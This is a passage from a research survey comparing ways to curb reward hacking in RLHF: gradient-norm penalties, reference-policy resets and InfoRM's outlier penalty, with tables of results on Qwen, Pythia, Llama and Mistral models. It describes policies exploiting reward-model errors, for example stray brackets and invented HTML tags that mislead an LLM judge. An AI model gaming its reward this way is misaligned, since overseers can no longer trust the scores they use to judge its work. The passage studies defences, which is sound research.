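*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the policy's gradient. The idea is that reward errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in the score. If true quality varies smoothly, such a peak must be an error. Estimating the new penalty requires computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small step. In one setup this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

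The table compares the two penalties on Qwen2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm scores are win rates against reference responses, and the other scores are accuracies on grade-school mathematics.

| Task and reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
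| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

A KL penalty lowered accuracy when fixed rules supplied the reward, which fits the trend towards dropping the penalty in that setting. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, and adding KL prevented the collapse. The judge was given the correct answer, but in the smaller model's runs, stray brackets and invented HTML tags still led it to misjudge answers.

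The same paper explains why resetting the reference policy during training can help. In theory, the optimal policy after i resets is the same as the optimal policy under a single KL penalty with coefficient β/i. In practice, a smaller β did not match the resets, which raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. The paper attributes the difference to the path of training, because between resets the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in flatter regions, where the reward model proved more accurate. Resets made little difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 82.0% against 82.5%.

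The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. The reward can also be wrong where it is flat. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters.

### Penalising outliers in the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures distance inside the reward model. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers and learns to keep only information that helps predict preferences. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the reference policy's responses in this compressed space. The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response is from the average reference response, relative to the spread of reference responses in each direction.

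For reward models that are linear in their features, Zhao and colleagues' uncertainty deduction is proportional to nearly the same distance. Miao and colleagues also show that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism. Unlike chi-squared, their penalty allows a response with very unusual wording if its compressed representation looks ordinary.

They trained policies against InfoRM with either this penalty or KL, and GPT-4 compared the responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the outlier penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

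| Model | Helpfulness prompts: won, lost | Harmlessness prompts: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0, 13.0 | 30.0, 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7, 15.9 | 33.3, 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2, 17.0 | 31.6, 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4, 16.8 | 32.0, 26.0 |

The lead is large on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM had already eliminated visible reward hacking without any penalty, but only four to six points on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained. Most of the gain over KL therefore seems to come from restricting the policy less, and a weaker KL penalty might have produced part of the same gain.

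The KL penalty also worked well where hacking was common. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without one, winning 37.8% of comparisons and losing 29.7%.

The outlier penalty depends on InfoRM's compressed space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. Even in InfoRM's space, the penalty misses bad responses that the reward model represents as typical.
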